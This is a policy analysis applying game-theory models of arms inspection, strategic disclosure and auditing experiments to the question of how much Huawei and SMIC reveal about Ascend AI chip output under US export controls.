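### How often ambiguity helps

Ambiguity can be better for the big power too, but only at some costs of arming. In the example, if a programme costs less than about 0.68, every small power arms with or without inspection, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity and opportunists prefer to inspect. Between 0.68 and 0.87, ambiguity reduces arming, but some opportunists still prefer to inspect. The range from 0.87 to about 0.94 is the only one in which every kind of big power prefers ambiguity. Above that, a normal small power wouldn't arm even if it couldn't hide that it was unarmed, and the usual case for inspections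 holds.

That range is narrow, although other numbers could widen it. Benson and Wen reached a similar conclusion with different models, one with inspections and one without. In both, the big power can also pay the small one to give up its weapons. They found that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections usually reduce arming and conflict. The big power is also more willing to pay when it can see what it is paying for. This may help explain why 190 countries belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and only four were outside it.

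Benson and Wen also raise a puzzle about bluffing. If doubt alone kept a country safe, the country would never need to arm, everyone would realise this, and the doubt would vanish. Deterrence by doubt therefore works only if countries that rely on it sometimes arm.

### The same game with export controls

Neither paper is about chips, so what follows is an analogy. Washington represents the big power, and a Chinese producer backed by Beijing represents the small one. Attacking corresponds to tightening export controls. Arming corresponds to investing in Chinese lithography machines, memory and materials, so that later controls do less damage. An opportunist is an administration that would tighten controls if it knew the producer still relied on foreign machines, but not if the producer could manage without them.

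An inspection might find that a plant printed every difficult layer on Dutch machines and had only a few months of spare parts. An opportunist would then know which weaknesses to exploit. A producer that expected inspectors would have a strong reason to replace those machines before they arrived, even at great expense. A producer that had already replaced them might not want to prove it either, if Washington would take its independence as evidence of a military programme and respond in some other way.

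Washington would find it hard to make a credible promise of restraint. Congress can impose controls itself, and the MATCH Act shows that it is willing to try. The administration has both tightened and loosened controls within a year. Beijing knows that a president who offered to leave the controls unchanged in return for inspections could not bind Congress or the next president.

The attack in the model happens once and removes the threat, whereas a government adds sanctions gradually and can lift them. This could make Washington's promises easier to believe, because it could relax the controls a little after each inspection, and Beijing could stop the inspections if Washington broke its word. It could also make matters worse, because each inspection might help Washington choose its next restriction.

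The order of events also differs. In the model, the small power arms before the attack and can do nothing afterwards. But Chinese companies can keep developing their own tools after the controls tighten, and have more reason to. Washington therefore has to count faster Chinese investment as a drawback of tightening, which the model does not include.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a normal small power gets nothing from its weapons in peacetime, but Chinese tools would be useful to China even if the controls never changed. Baliga and Sjöström say that their main results still hold if the peacetime benefit is small. China's benefit is probably large, and the state is already spending heavily on its chip industry, which resembles the case in which the small power arms whatever happens. If so, inspections would do little to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and the argument that Washington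 is better off not knowing would be much weaker, though a Chinese producer would still have good reason to refuse inspections.

Baliga and Sjöström left two complications for later work, and both matter for chips. First, weapons programmes take several steps, and a country partway through may be especially vulnerable. China's toolmaking is partway through, since it has some of the machines it needs but not others. Second, several big powers may face the same small one. The Netherlands and Japan also control exports of chipmaking tools, and what persuades one government to hold back may not persuade another.

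### Strong producers that look weak

Doubt about a weak state's strength protects it, but a strong state may also want to appear weak. In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea believed they faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) asked why China had hidden an army that might have deterred the American advance if visible.

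In Slantchev's model, a state demands a share of something in dispute from a rival that doesn't know whether the state is strong or weak. The rival can accept or fight. If it chooses to fight, it can first mobilise more forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. The strong state would therefore like to look strong while it bargains but weak if war breaks out. It sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak state would, which gets it less if the rival accepts but leaves the rival less prepared if it fights.

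In Slantchev's equilibrium, a modest demand is poor evidence of weakness because strong states sometimes make it too. For example, if the rival believes there is a 60% chance that the state is strong, and would mobilise only above 50%, a strong state makes the modest demand two-thirds of the time. Out of 100 such states, 40 of the 60 strong ones and all 40 weak ones make it, so a rival that hears it puts the chance of strength at exactly 50% and does not mobilise.

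A chipmaker faces a similar choice. Revealing high output might convince Washington that controls are futile, but if it doesn't, Washington will know how much more it needs to restrict. A chipmaker that claims modest output gives up this chance of relief, but Washington will be less determined to restrict it.

In Slantchev's model, a strong state feigns weakness less often the more it would gain from catching its rival unprepared. The rival knows how much it could lose and mobilises on slight suspicion, so looking weak gives little protection. If American officials think a surprise Chinese breakthrough would be disastrous, they may tighten controls whatever SMIC publishes, in which case SMIC would gain little by understating its output.

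Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objected that Slantchev's result depends on the strong state having no easy way to prove its strength. If it had one, it would use it to get a better settlement and avoid the war, as in the unravelling argument.

Lindsey then built a model in which both strong and weak states hide their capability even though proof is free. The defender must guess which of two plans the attacker will use, and defends badly if it guesses wrong. Only the attacker knows how good its second plan is. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic alternative to invading Sicily, but they drew some German forces away by making it look as if an army was ready to attack Greece. The Allies were weak by Lindsey's definition because their second plan was worthless, and they gained by hiding this. A state with an excellent second plan also gains by hiding it.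 For some costs of war, states with very weak or very strong second plans conceal them and fight, while those in between disclose and settle.

American export enforcement officials face a similar problem because they can't watch every route by which restricted parts might reach China. A producer with one route benefits if officials spread their efforts over five, while a producer with five benefits if officials watch only one. Both would refuse an inspection that traced their parts, so Washington could not infer from a refusal which kind of producer it was dealing with.

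### Showing the process and hiding the supplier

Producers can also disclose some things and hide others. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, considered military capabilities that may stop working once a rival learns of them. They proposed that governments ask how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. In their example, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications was hard to replace, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, by contrast, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic when a Korean airliner was shot down. It could get similar information from other sources, and the Soviet forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

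In *Conceal or Reveal* (2019), Green and Long applied the idea to long peacetime rivalries and found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it and if the rival may not be able to respond.

By these tests, a chipmaker has little reason to hide a new process node (a new generation of manufacturing technique). It can repeat the process at other plants with similar machines, and Washington can't take back machines that are already in China. Buyers can also cut open a finished chip and see how the plant made it. The chipmaker would have more reason to hide a node if the MATCH Act passed, because limits on servicing would let Washington affect installed machines.

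Suppose a small trading company supplies a plant with a restricted part that the plant cannot buy elsewhere. Washington could add the company to the Entity List within days of learning its name, and the plant might need years to find or develop a substitute. The plant should therefore keep the supplier secret even while boasting about its manufacturing process.

Green and Long also suggest revealing what a capability can do while hiding how it works, as the United States did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their later article, Holmes (2020) likewise argued that a state can conceal and reveal at the same time. His example was China's navy, which displays impressive destroyers but keeps their technical details secret. Holmes added that crews can't practise realistically with a weapon that is kept totally secret.

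Even if a chip producer reveals only its output, outsiders may be able to work backwards from a credible figure to a supplier that the company never mentioned. If Huawei proved that it had made a million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, analysts would calculate that the chips needed about 6 million more stacks of high-bandwidth memory than Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make that year. Those stacks would have to come from a stockpile, a foreign supplier or a Chinese plant that had done much better than expected, and American officials would start looking for the source.

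Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, argue that a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that concealment delays a rival's response, while partial disclosure can provoke the rival into spending money on defences against a capability it only partly understands. Both papers add to the reasons for caution about Chinese announcements, because a weak producer may be the most eager to publicise its one good product.

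### Agreements that expose too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states seldom agree to limit weapons when they could monitor each other and save money. In their model, one state can arm, and the other may respond with war, its own build-up or sanctions, all of which are costly. An agreement requires the first state to allow inspections unless the second can learn enough from its own intelligence.

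For an agreement to hold, the state that might cheat must have more to lose than to gain. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the value of the agreement that cheating would destroy, G is the gain from successful arming and k is its cost. If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 3 and τ has to be at least 22%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Imperfect monitoring is enough because both states want to keep the agreement.

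There is also a maximum level of access, called the security requirement, above which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. Inspectors who look for banned weapons, for example, may also learn where a base is weak. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of access would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

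Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in American dealings with Iraq after 1990, in attempts at arms control between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad limits because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them to vary in period and type of weapon, so the cases can't show how often the conflict decides the outcome.

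Advanced chip plants are in some ways easier to monitor because they are large, few in number and slow to build. But the same production lines can make phone processors and AI dies, so an outsider who counted the plants would still not know how many Ascend chips they produce. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this mixture of civilian and military uses as a general obstacle to agreements, since states want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits.

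To separate the two products, inspectors would probably need to enter the plant or see its production records. They might then also learn which machines the plant uses, who maintains them, where its chemicals come from and how many dies fail. These are the facts a sanctioned company has most reason to hide. A reliable count could easily require more access than the company could safely allow.

New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's more recent argument that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can enable arms control and affect how intrusive the verification is. But a new leader in Washington could also ignore the previous administration's promises.

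In Coe and Vaynman's model, the damage comes from what inspectors learn beyond the fact they came to check, so a narrower inspection or an enforceable limit on the use of the data could help. Narrowing the inspection would not solve the problem in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where revealing the fact itself does the damage. If learning that Huawei made 1.5 million chips would lead Washington to tighten its controls, Huawei would have a reason to refuse even an inspection that revealed only that number.

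## Experiments on misreporting and auditing

The models of talk and inspection assume that people calculate whether a lie would benefit them and lie whenever it would. Economists have tested parts of these models on students playing for small sums. A larger experiment in India tested ways of getting accurate reports about factories whose owners would rather hide the truth.

### One message to two listeners

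Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons' model on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one player, the sender. The sender told another player, the receiver, that it was heads or tails, and was free to lie. The receiver then chose one of two actions. Both players' earnings depended on the coin and the action, and everyone knew the payoffs.

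The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, where one sender gave two receivers the same message. Each three-player game combined two of the two-player games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. The students changed partners and roles every round, and 25 points were worth a dollar.

In the mutual discipline game, the sender always wanted one receiver to believe tails and the other to believe heads. In the notation used earlier, v1 = −10, v2 = 20, w1 = 20 and w2 = −10, so both totals are 10 and the sender does best by telling the truth in public. Senders told the truth 94% of the time when both receivers were listening, compared with 43% and 63% when they addressed one receiver at a time, which is not far from the 50% expected if messages carried no information.

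Subversion, where a second listener makes the sender less truthful, also appeared, but more weakly. Senders told the truth 97% of the time when speaking only to a receiver who shared their interests, and 80% of the time when a receiver with opposing interests was also listening. The theory predicts a fall to 50%.

| Game | Gain from truth in public, if believed (points) | Truth told to each receiver alone | Truth told in public | Public message believed by each receiver |
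|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 35 | 97%, 96% | 100% | 98%, 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 10 | 96%, 72% | 92% | 97%, 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 10 | 43%, 63% | 94% | 95%, 92% |
| Subversion | −5 | 97%, 72% | 80% | 22%, 69% |
| No communication | −35 | 72%, 63% | 56% | 55%, 70% |

Senders were often more honest than their interests required. Battaglini and Makarov report in the published version of the study that some players were systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers.

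The receivers made larger mistakes than the senders. In the one-sided discipline game, the second receiver's interests conflicted with the sender's, but the sender had more to gain from being honest with the first. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the second receivers believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the second receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the first receiver. In the subversion game, the first receivers believed the message 22% of the time, although it was true 80% of the time. They would have earned more by believing it.

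An American analyst could make the same mistake by dismissing a Huawei figure because Huawei has a reason to mislead Washington, without asking how much the figure would hurt Huawei in Beijing. The students made fewer errors with practice, especially in the games they found hardest. But they saw the coin after every round, whereas the analyst may never learn how many chips Huawei made.

The experiment supports mutual discipline only where the stakes are clear. The sender earned 30 points for telling the truth and 20 for lying, and all three players could work this out. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knows the corresponding numbers, and the experiment did not include a game in which the two temptations were almost equal. Its subversion game also fits chipmakers imperfectly, because the sender wanted the second receiver to be wrong whichever way the coin fell, whereas a chipmaker that fears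 sanctions wants Washington to believe output is low whether or not it is.

### A sender who always wants to look small

A producer whose funders can read its books may have reasons only to understate its public figure. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, studied a similar incentive with 216 students in Maastricht. In each group of three, one player acted as an established firm that knew whether its market was small, medium or large, each equally likely. That player sent one message to both of the others, who acted as firms deciding whether to enter the market.

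A firm that stayed out earned 4. Each firm in the market earned 4 + 2(c − m), where c was 1.5, 2.5 or 4 depending on the market's size and m was the number of firms in it, including the established one. A lone entrant to a small market therefore earned 3, while two entrants to a large one earned 6 each. The established firm always did best if nobody entered, so in theory its messages should have carried no information.

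Senders told the truth 43% of the time. When the market was large, they said so in 19% of cases and called it small in 59%. Li and Peeters estimated that senders behaved as if about 14% of them always told the truth and the rest chose their messages regardless of the market's size, usually saying "small".

These frequencies imply that after a "small" message the market was small 39% of the time, little better than the one-in-three chance a receiver would have assumed without the message. A "large" message, which went against the sender's interest, was more informative, but the market was large only 49% of the time. Roughly a quarter of all lies exaggerated the market's size, which cost the senders money. Li and Peeters found little sign that spite was the motive, and suggested that some senders may have wanted to avoid looking selfish.

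The entrants recognized that the messages were informative, entering 45% of the time after "small" and 81% after "large". But they earned an average of 4.14, compared with 4.11 in a version of the game without messages and 4.69 in one where they knew the market's size.

Li and Peeters blame excessive caution. They calculated that, given how senders behaved, entrants should have entered 61% of the time after "small" and every time after "large". But caution can't be the whole explanation. Even at those rates, entrants would have entered 66% of the time in small markets and 69% in large ones, because senders said "small" so often in both. The messages contained too little information to help even a better reader much. If a chipmaker's only strong incentive is to look weak, a low published output figure is likely to be about as uninformative.

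### Checkable and uncheckable messages

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) studied the opposite temptation with 384 New York University students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver won $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chose a rule for what to say about each colour. After seeing it, the sender could secretly change the rule. The computer followed the original rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the version of the game, and otherwise followed the new one. In the checkable versions, the sender could only name the ball's true colour or send a neutral message. In the uncheckable versions, the sender could say anything.

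Fréchette and colleagues scored the messages by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. A score of 1 means the messages fully revealed the colour, and 0 means they were no help in guessing it.

| Chance that the original rule applied | Checkable: theory | Checkable: observed | Uncheckable: theory | Uncheckable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
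| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The 20% version most closely resembles a producer that promises openness but can change its mind after seeing its own figures. Checkable messages revealed almost everything, much as the unravelling argument predicts. Uncheckable messages carried a little information: a rational receiver would on average have put the chance of red at 41% when the ball was red and 30% when it was blue. Neither figure is high enough to make red the better guess.

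In theory, whether messages can be checked makes no difference when the original rule always applies. A sender with uncheckable messages should promise to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. "Red" is then true half the time, which is just enough to make guessing red worthwhile. A sender with checkable messages can get the same result by sending the neutral message in those cases. In practice, checkable messages were far more informative, at 0.77 against 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if the rule did not bind them. These senders proved what they could when messages were checkable and revealed little otherwise.

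For chips, this favours figures that outsiders can check over even a binding promise to follow an honest reporting method. But the experiment had only one listener, and everyone knew that the sender wanted a guess of red, so avoiding the subject looked suspicious. Avoiding the subject might not look suspicious when both Beijing and Washington are listening. Fréchette and colleagues also cite experiments in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and field studies in which firms did not volunteer food labels or restaurant hygiene grades in the way that the unravelling argument predicts.

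### How far the students resemble a government

In the mutual discipline game, the difference between telling the truth and lying was worth 40 cents. With so little at stake, some students may have told the truth simply because they dislike lying. A company or ministry with billions of dollars at stake probably has fewer scruples, and it can have several people review a statement before releasing it. The rates of honesty in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how often Chinese figures are true.

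The differences between games are more useful. Senders became more honest when a second listener gave them an incentive to tell the truth, and a government has more time and staff than a student to notice such an incentive. It also has more ways to avoid this pressure, such as briefing its funders privately. The students met new partners every round, so they had no reputation to protect, whereas Huawei and SMIC publish figures every year to many of the same readers.

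In Fréchette and colleagues' checkable games, the computer made it impossible to name the wrong colour, but at a real factory a person has to do the checking, and that person may also have reasons to lie.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits of heavily polluting plants by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

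Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants that they judged subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
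- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned of possible back-checks. The auditors had reported airborne particles at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of these plants. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors had apparently invented figures that complied with the law without being low enough to attract attention. They even failed to report that some plants were very clean, perhaps because writing down a figure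 just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better auditors.

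About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

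Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked, and back-checks would do less if auditors still needed to please the plants that hired them. But reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that these payments had a separate effect.

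Gujarat later changed its regular audit scheme. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations and supported this one, the regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, also dates the reform to 2015. The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

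The Gujarat experiment is better evidence for a chip agreement than the laboratory games, because the plants were real businesses that could lose their electricity. Under the new system, the plants still had as much reason to look clean, but they could no longer choose or pay their auditors. If China selected and paid the inspectors of its own chip plants, they would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors. Inspectors who depended on Washington for their jobs might have a conflict in the other direction.

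The experiment is less informative about inspections of a powerful state. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or send a second team without warning, and the plants in the study each had less than about $2 million of capital. No outside body has comparable power over Beijing, which could expel inspectors or pressure them. Even in Gujarat, around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system had no clear effect on that share. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were staying out of the system.

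Pollution is also easier to measure twice than chip output. A second team could return to the same pipe or chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. At a chip plant, the wafers the first team counted might have left the plant before a second team arrived.

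## What Huawei, SMIC and Beijing have said about output

Without inspections, the companies' public statements are the closest thing to a declaration of Ascend output. Huawei and SMIC have an incentive to talk freely about performance and release dates, which impress customers, and to avoid disclosing wafer counts, yields and the name of the manufacturer, which could help Washington. They largely avoid disclosing yields and the manufacturer, but Huawei has said more about quantities than these incentives would suggest.

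The table lists the main statements since 2024. "Up" means a statement makes the producer look stronger, and "down" means weaker. "Silent" means a journalist asked for a figure and did not get one. A speech that leaves out yields does not count as "silent", because chip companies rarely discuss yields.

| Date | Speaker and main audience | Subject | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Huawei manager, at a Chinese chip conference | Performance | Up |
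| 2024 | Huawei, to a Hong Kong newspaper | Sales volume | Silent |
| June 2025 | Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, to Chinese state media | Performance | Down |
| September 2025 | Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, to customers | Dates and large systems | Up |
| September 2025 | Eric Xu, to customers and press | Single chips | Down |
| 2026 | Huawei, to engineers at the ISCAS conference | Dates and performance | Up |
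| September 2026 | David Wang, a Huawei chairman, to customers | Dates | Up |
| September 2026 | Eric Xu, to journalists | Market share | Up |
| September 2026 | Eric Xu, to journalists | Supply | Down |
| September 2026 | Eric Xu, to journalists | Manufacturing process | Silent |
| November 2026 | Zhao Haijun, co-head of SMIC, to investors and press | Revenue and demand | Up |

### Performance and dates

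In 2024 a Huawei manager said that the Ascend 910B, an earlier chip, gave 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some training tests and beat it by 20% in others, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*. But the South China Morning Post reported that year that Huawei declined to say how many AI chips it sold, although the head of its Ascend business said that it had 40 hardware partners.

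In September 2025, Huawei, which had long been secretive about its chips, was announcing plans years ahead, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). In his keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025) gave release quarters for four chips up to the end of 2028, along with their computing power and, for most of them, memory. He did not say in this part of the speech how many chips Huawei would make, or where.

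The boldest claims were about SuperPoDs, Huawei's name for machines that link hundreds or thousands of chips into one computer. Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of a system Nvidia planned for 2026. He was modest about single chips, and said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing technology for a relatively long time. China Daily (2025) quoted him as saying that Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's because sanctions prevented the company from using TSMC's plants. Three months earlier, Ren had told Chinese state media that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements in AI chips.

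The claims about systems mattered in Washington. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report on the decision to allow H200 sales. White House officials had reportedly focused on CloudMatrix 384, a cloud service that runs on Huawei's 384-chip machines, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72. The committee objected that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips. It also complained that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips. As evidence, it cited the Reuters article about Ren's remark, whose headline was that America was exaggerating.

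At ISCAS, an engineering conference on circuits, Huawei promised to double performance per chip from the 950 to the 960 and again to the 970. Epoch AI expects the 950 and 960 to use the same SMIC process and the 970 to use one only 20% denser, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which use more silicon per chip. If a 960 contained four of the 950's dies instead of two, the illustrative plant with 5,000 wafers a month would make about 1 million 960s a year instead of nearly 2.1 million 950s, with the same total computing power. Doubling the performance of each chip therefore need not increase the total computing power that China can make.

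Xu described the slower memory in the 950PR, the version of the 950 for the first stage of answering a user's request, as a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

Huawei may also understate its chips' performance in published specifications to stay below American export-control thresholds, according to unnamed industry experts cited in *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report from Открытые системы. This is weak evidence. The Entity List restricts Huawei by name, however fast its chips are, so publishing lower specifications would not free it from those controls.

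### Quantities

Huawei publishes some quantities, usually as numbers of machines. In September 2025 Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip SuperPoDs to over 20 customers. A year later the total had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If every machine was full, the first total represents at least 115,000 chips and the second at least 384,000. These totals leave out the Ascend chips that the company sells in other forms, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for 2025 alone at 800,000 chips. The machine counts don't measure SMIC's output either, because the machines may contain dies made elsewhere.

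Another figure may describe a plan rather than actual output. In a release of 17 September 2026, Huawei (2026) announced that a cluster of 256,000 Atlas 950 cards was "already being deployed", but did not say how many cards were in place. The Atlas 950 uses the 950DT, the training version of the chip, and Xu told journalists the same day that machines based on that chip were still in testing. With one chip per card, the finished cluster would need about four-fifths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

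Xu's other remarks that day made output sound small. He said that the amount of the 950PR on the market was not very large, that Huawei could supply only what the industry produced, and that exports were tiny. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, treated the shortage as the main news for foreign readers. Xu's remarks suggest that Huawei does not always exaggerate when it talks about volume. They may still have helped Huawei, since Xu used the shortage to ask the supply chain to expand faster.

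Unnamed sources have provided more figures. The Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to AI Directory. The number of chips this implies depends on their average price. At $8,000 per chip, $12 billion would mean 1.5 million chips, but at $20,000, which Epoch AI considers a reasonable guess for the 950DT, it would mean 600,000. The reports do not show whether Huawei wanted these expectations to become public.

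SMIC tells its shareholders about revenue and total capacity. It reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and Zhao said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. His examples, in Ma's report, were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which an AI server needs in addition to its main processors. Only an outside commentator mentioned SMIC's most sensitive technology, saying that China's 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes were making steady progress. American customers provided 7.8% of the quarter's revenue, or about $250 million, which gives SMIC a commercial reason not to draw attention to its work for Huawei.

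The Chinese company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said on its WeChat account that its lithography machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines. These were dry machines, which print coarser patterns than the immersion machines SMIC needs for advanced chips. The figure does not show how many machines were used or over how many years.

Official statistics are too broad to show how many AI chips China makes. The statistics bureau's monthly count of integrated circuits runs to tens of billions and counts an AI processor the same as a cheap power chip. Ma reports that exports of integrated circuits rose 111.1% to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, but that figure depends on prices as well as quantities and includes chips from foreign-owned plants in China. Huawei hardly exports its Ascend chips, so the figure is almost no guide to their output.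 The House committee's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials were rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. They could hardly do that without better figures than the published ones.

### Yields and the manufacturer

At the September 2026 session, a journalist asked Xu which parts of the manufacturing process were holding back Ascend production and how long the problem would last. 界面新闻 published a transcript of his full answer in *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. Xu said that China's bottlenecks were much the same as the world's, and that suppliers of memory and optical parts could charge high prices because demand far exceeded supply. He expected global supply to catch up with demand in about 2029 and thought China might take longer. He added that Huawei's own supply was considerable by the standards of its older businesses but far below what the AI industry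 wanted. He gave no yield figure or wafer count, and did not mention SMIC or lithography.

Huawei has been more willing to say who does not make its chips than who does. Xu complained in 2025 that the company could not use TSMC, at a time when the 910C still relied heavily on TSMC dies. In its letter, the House committee contrasted Huawei's praise for the 910C with its reluctance to acknowledge where the main components came from. The committee also wrote that Huawei announced a chip called the 910D in July 2025 and that SMIC would produce it. This may be a counter-example, but the letter cites a financial website, and the letter's wording leaves open whether Huawei itself named SMIC.

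In 2020 Huawei advertised its Kirin 9000 phone processor as a 5-nanometre chip. When it began selling a phone with a new Kirin in August 2023, it didn't describe the processor, and the research firm TechInsights had to take the phone apart to find that SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. The change suggests that sanctions made Huawei more secretive about manufacturing, but its motive is unclear. It may have been trying to mislead Washington, protecting SMIC from legal trouble or obeying an instruction from Beijing.

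Nvidia, which sells similar products and isn't under sanctions, doesn't publish the yields on its chips either, so Huawei's silence about yields may be ordinary trade secrecy. But Nvidia does name TSMC as its manufacturer, which makes Huawei's reluctance to name SMIC more unusual. Huawei has an obvious legal reason for this reluctance, because a public statement that SMIC makes the 950 could become evidence in an enforcement case under the American licensing rule of 2020. Chinese secrecy law might also forbid some disclosures.

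The rest of the pattern may reflect what customers need to know. A buyer planning a data centre needs a chip's performance and release date, but has much less use for its yield. An honest company with no interest in influencing Washington might therefore make much the same public statements as Huawei.

### Chinese and English versions

The Chinese and English summaries of Huawei's September 2026 session with journalists differ most on market share. In *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), published for Chinese readers, Xu says that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure but that, on the data Huawei can count, Ascend "should" already have overtaken Nvidia. In the English summary issued on 30 September, Huawei (2026) states without qualification that Ascend "has surpassed" Nvidia.

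The company was thus slightly more boastful abroad, though a translator could easily have dropped the qualification. Some Chinese headlines dropped it too, including 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), which put the supply shortage next to the claim. The English summary also omits the exchange about the manufacturing process, but it is abridged and links to the full session.

In both versions of the claim, Xu did not say whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power, or over what period. The claim is plausible, since ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had reported in June that Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in China. But it is weak evidence about output, because Ascend could pass Nvidia without making more chips if Nvidia's sales fell far enough.

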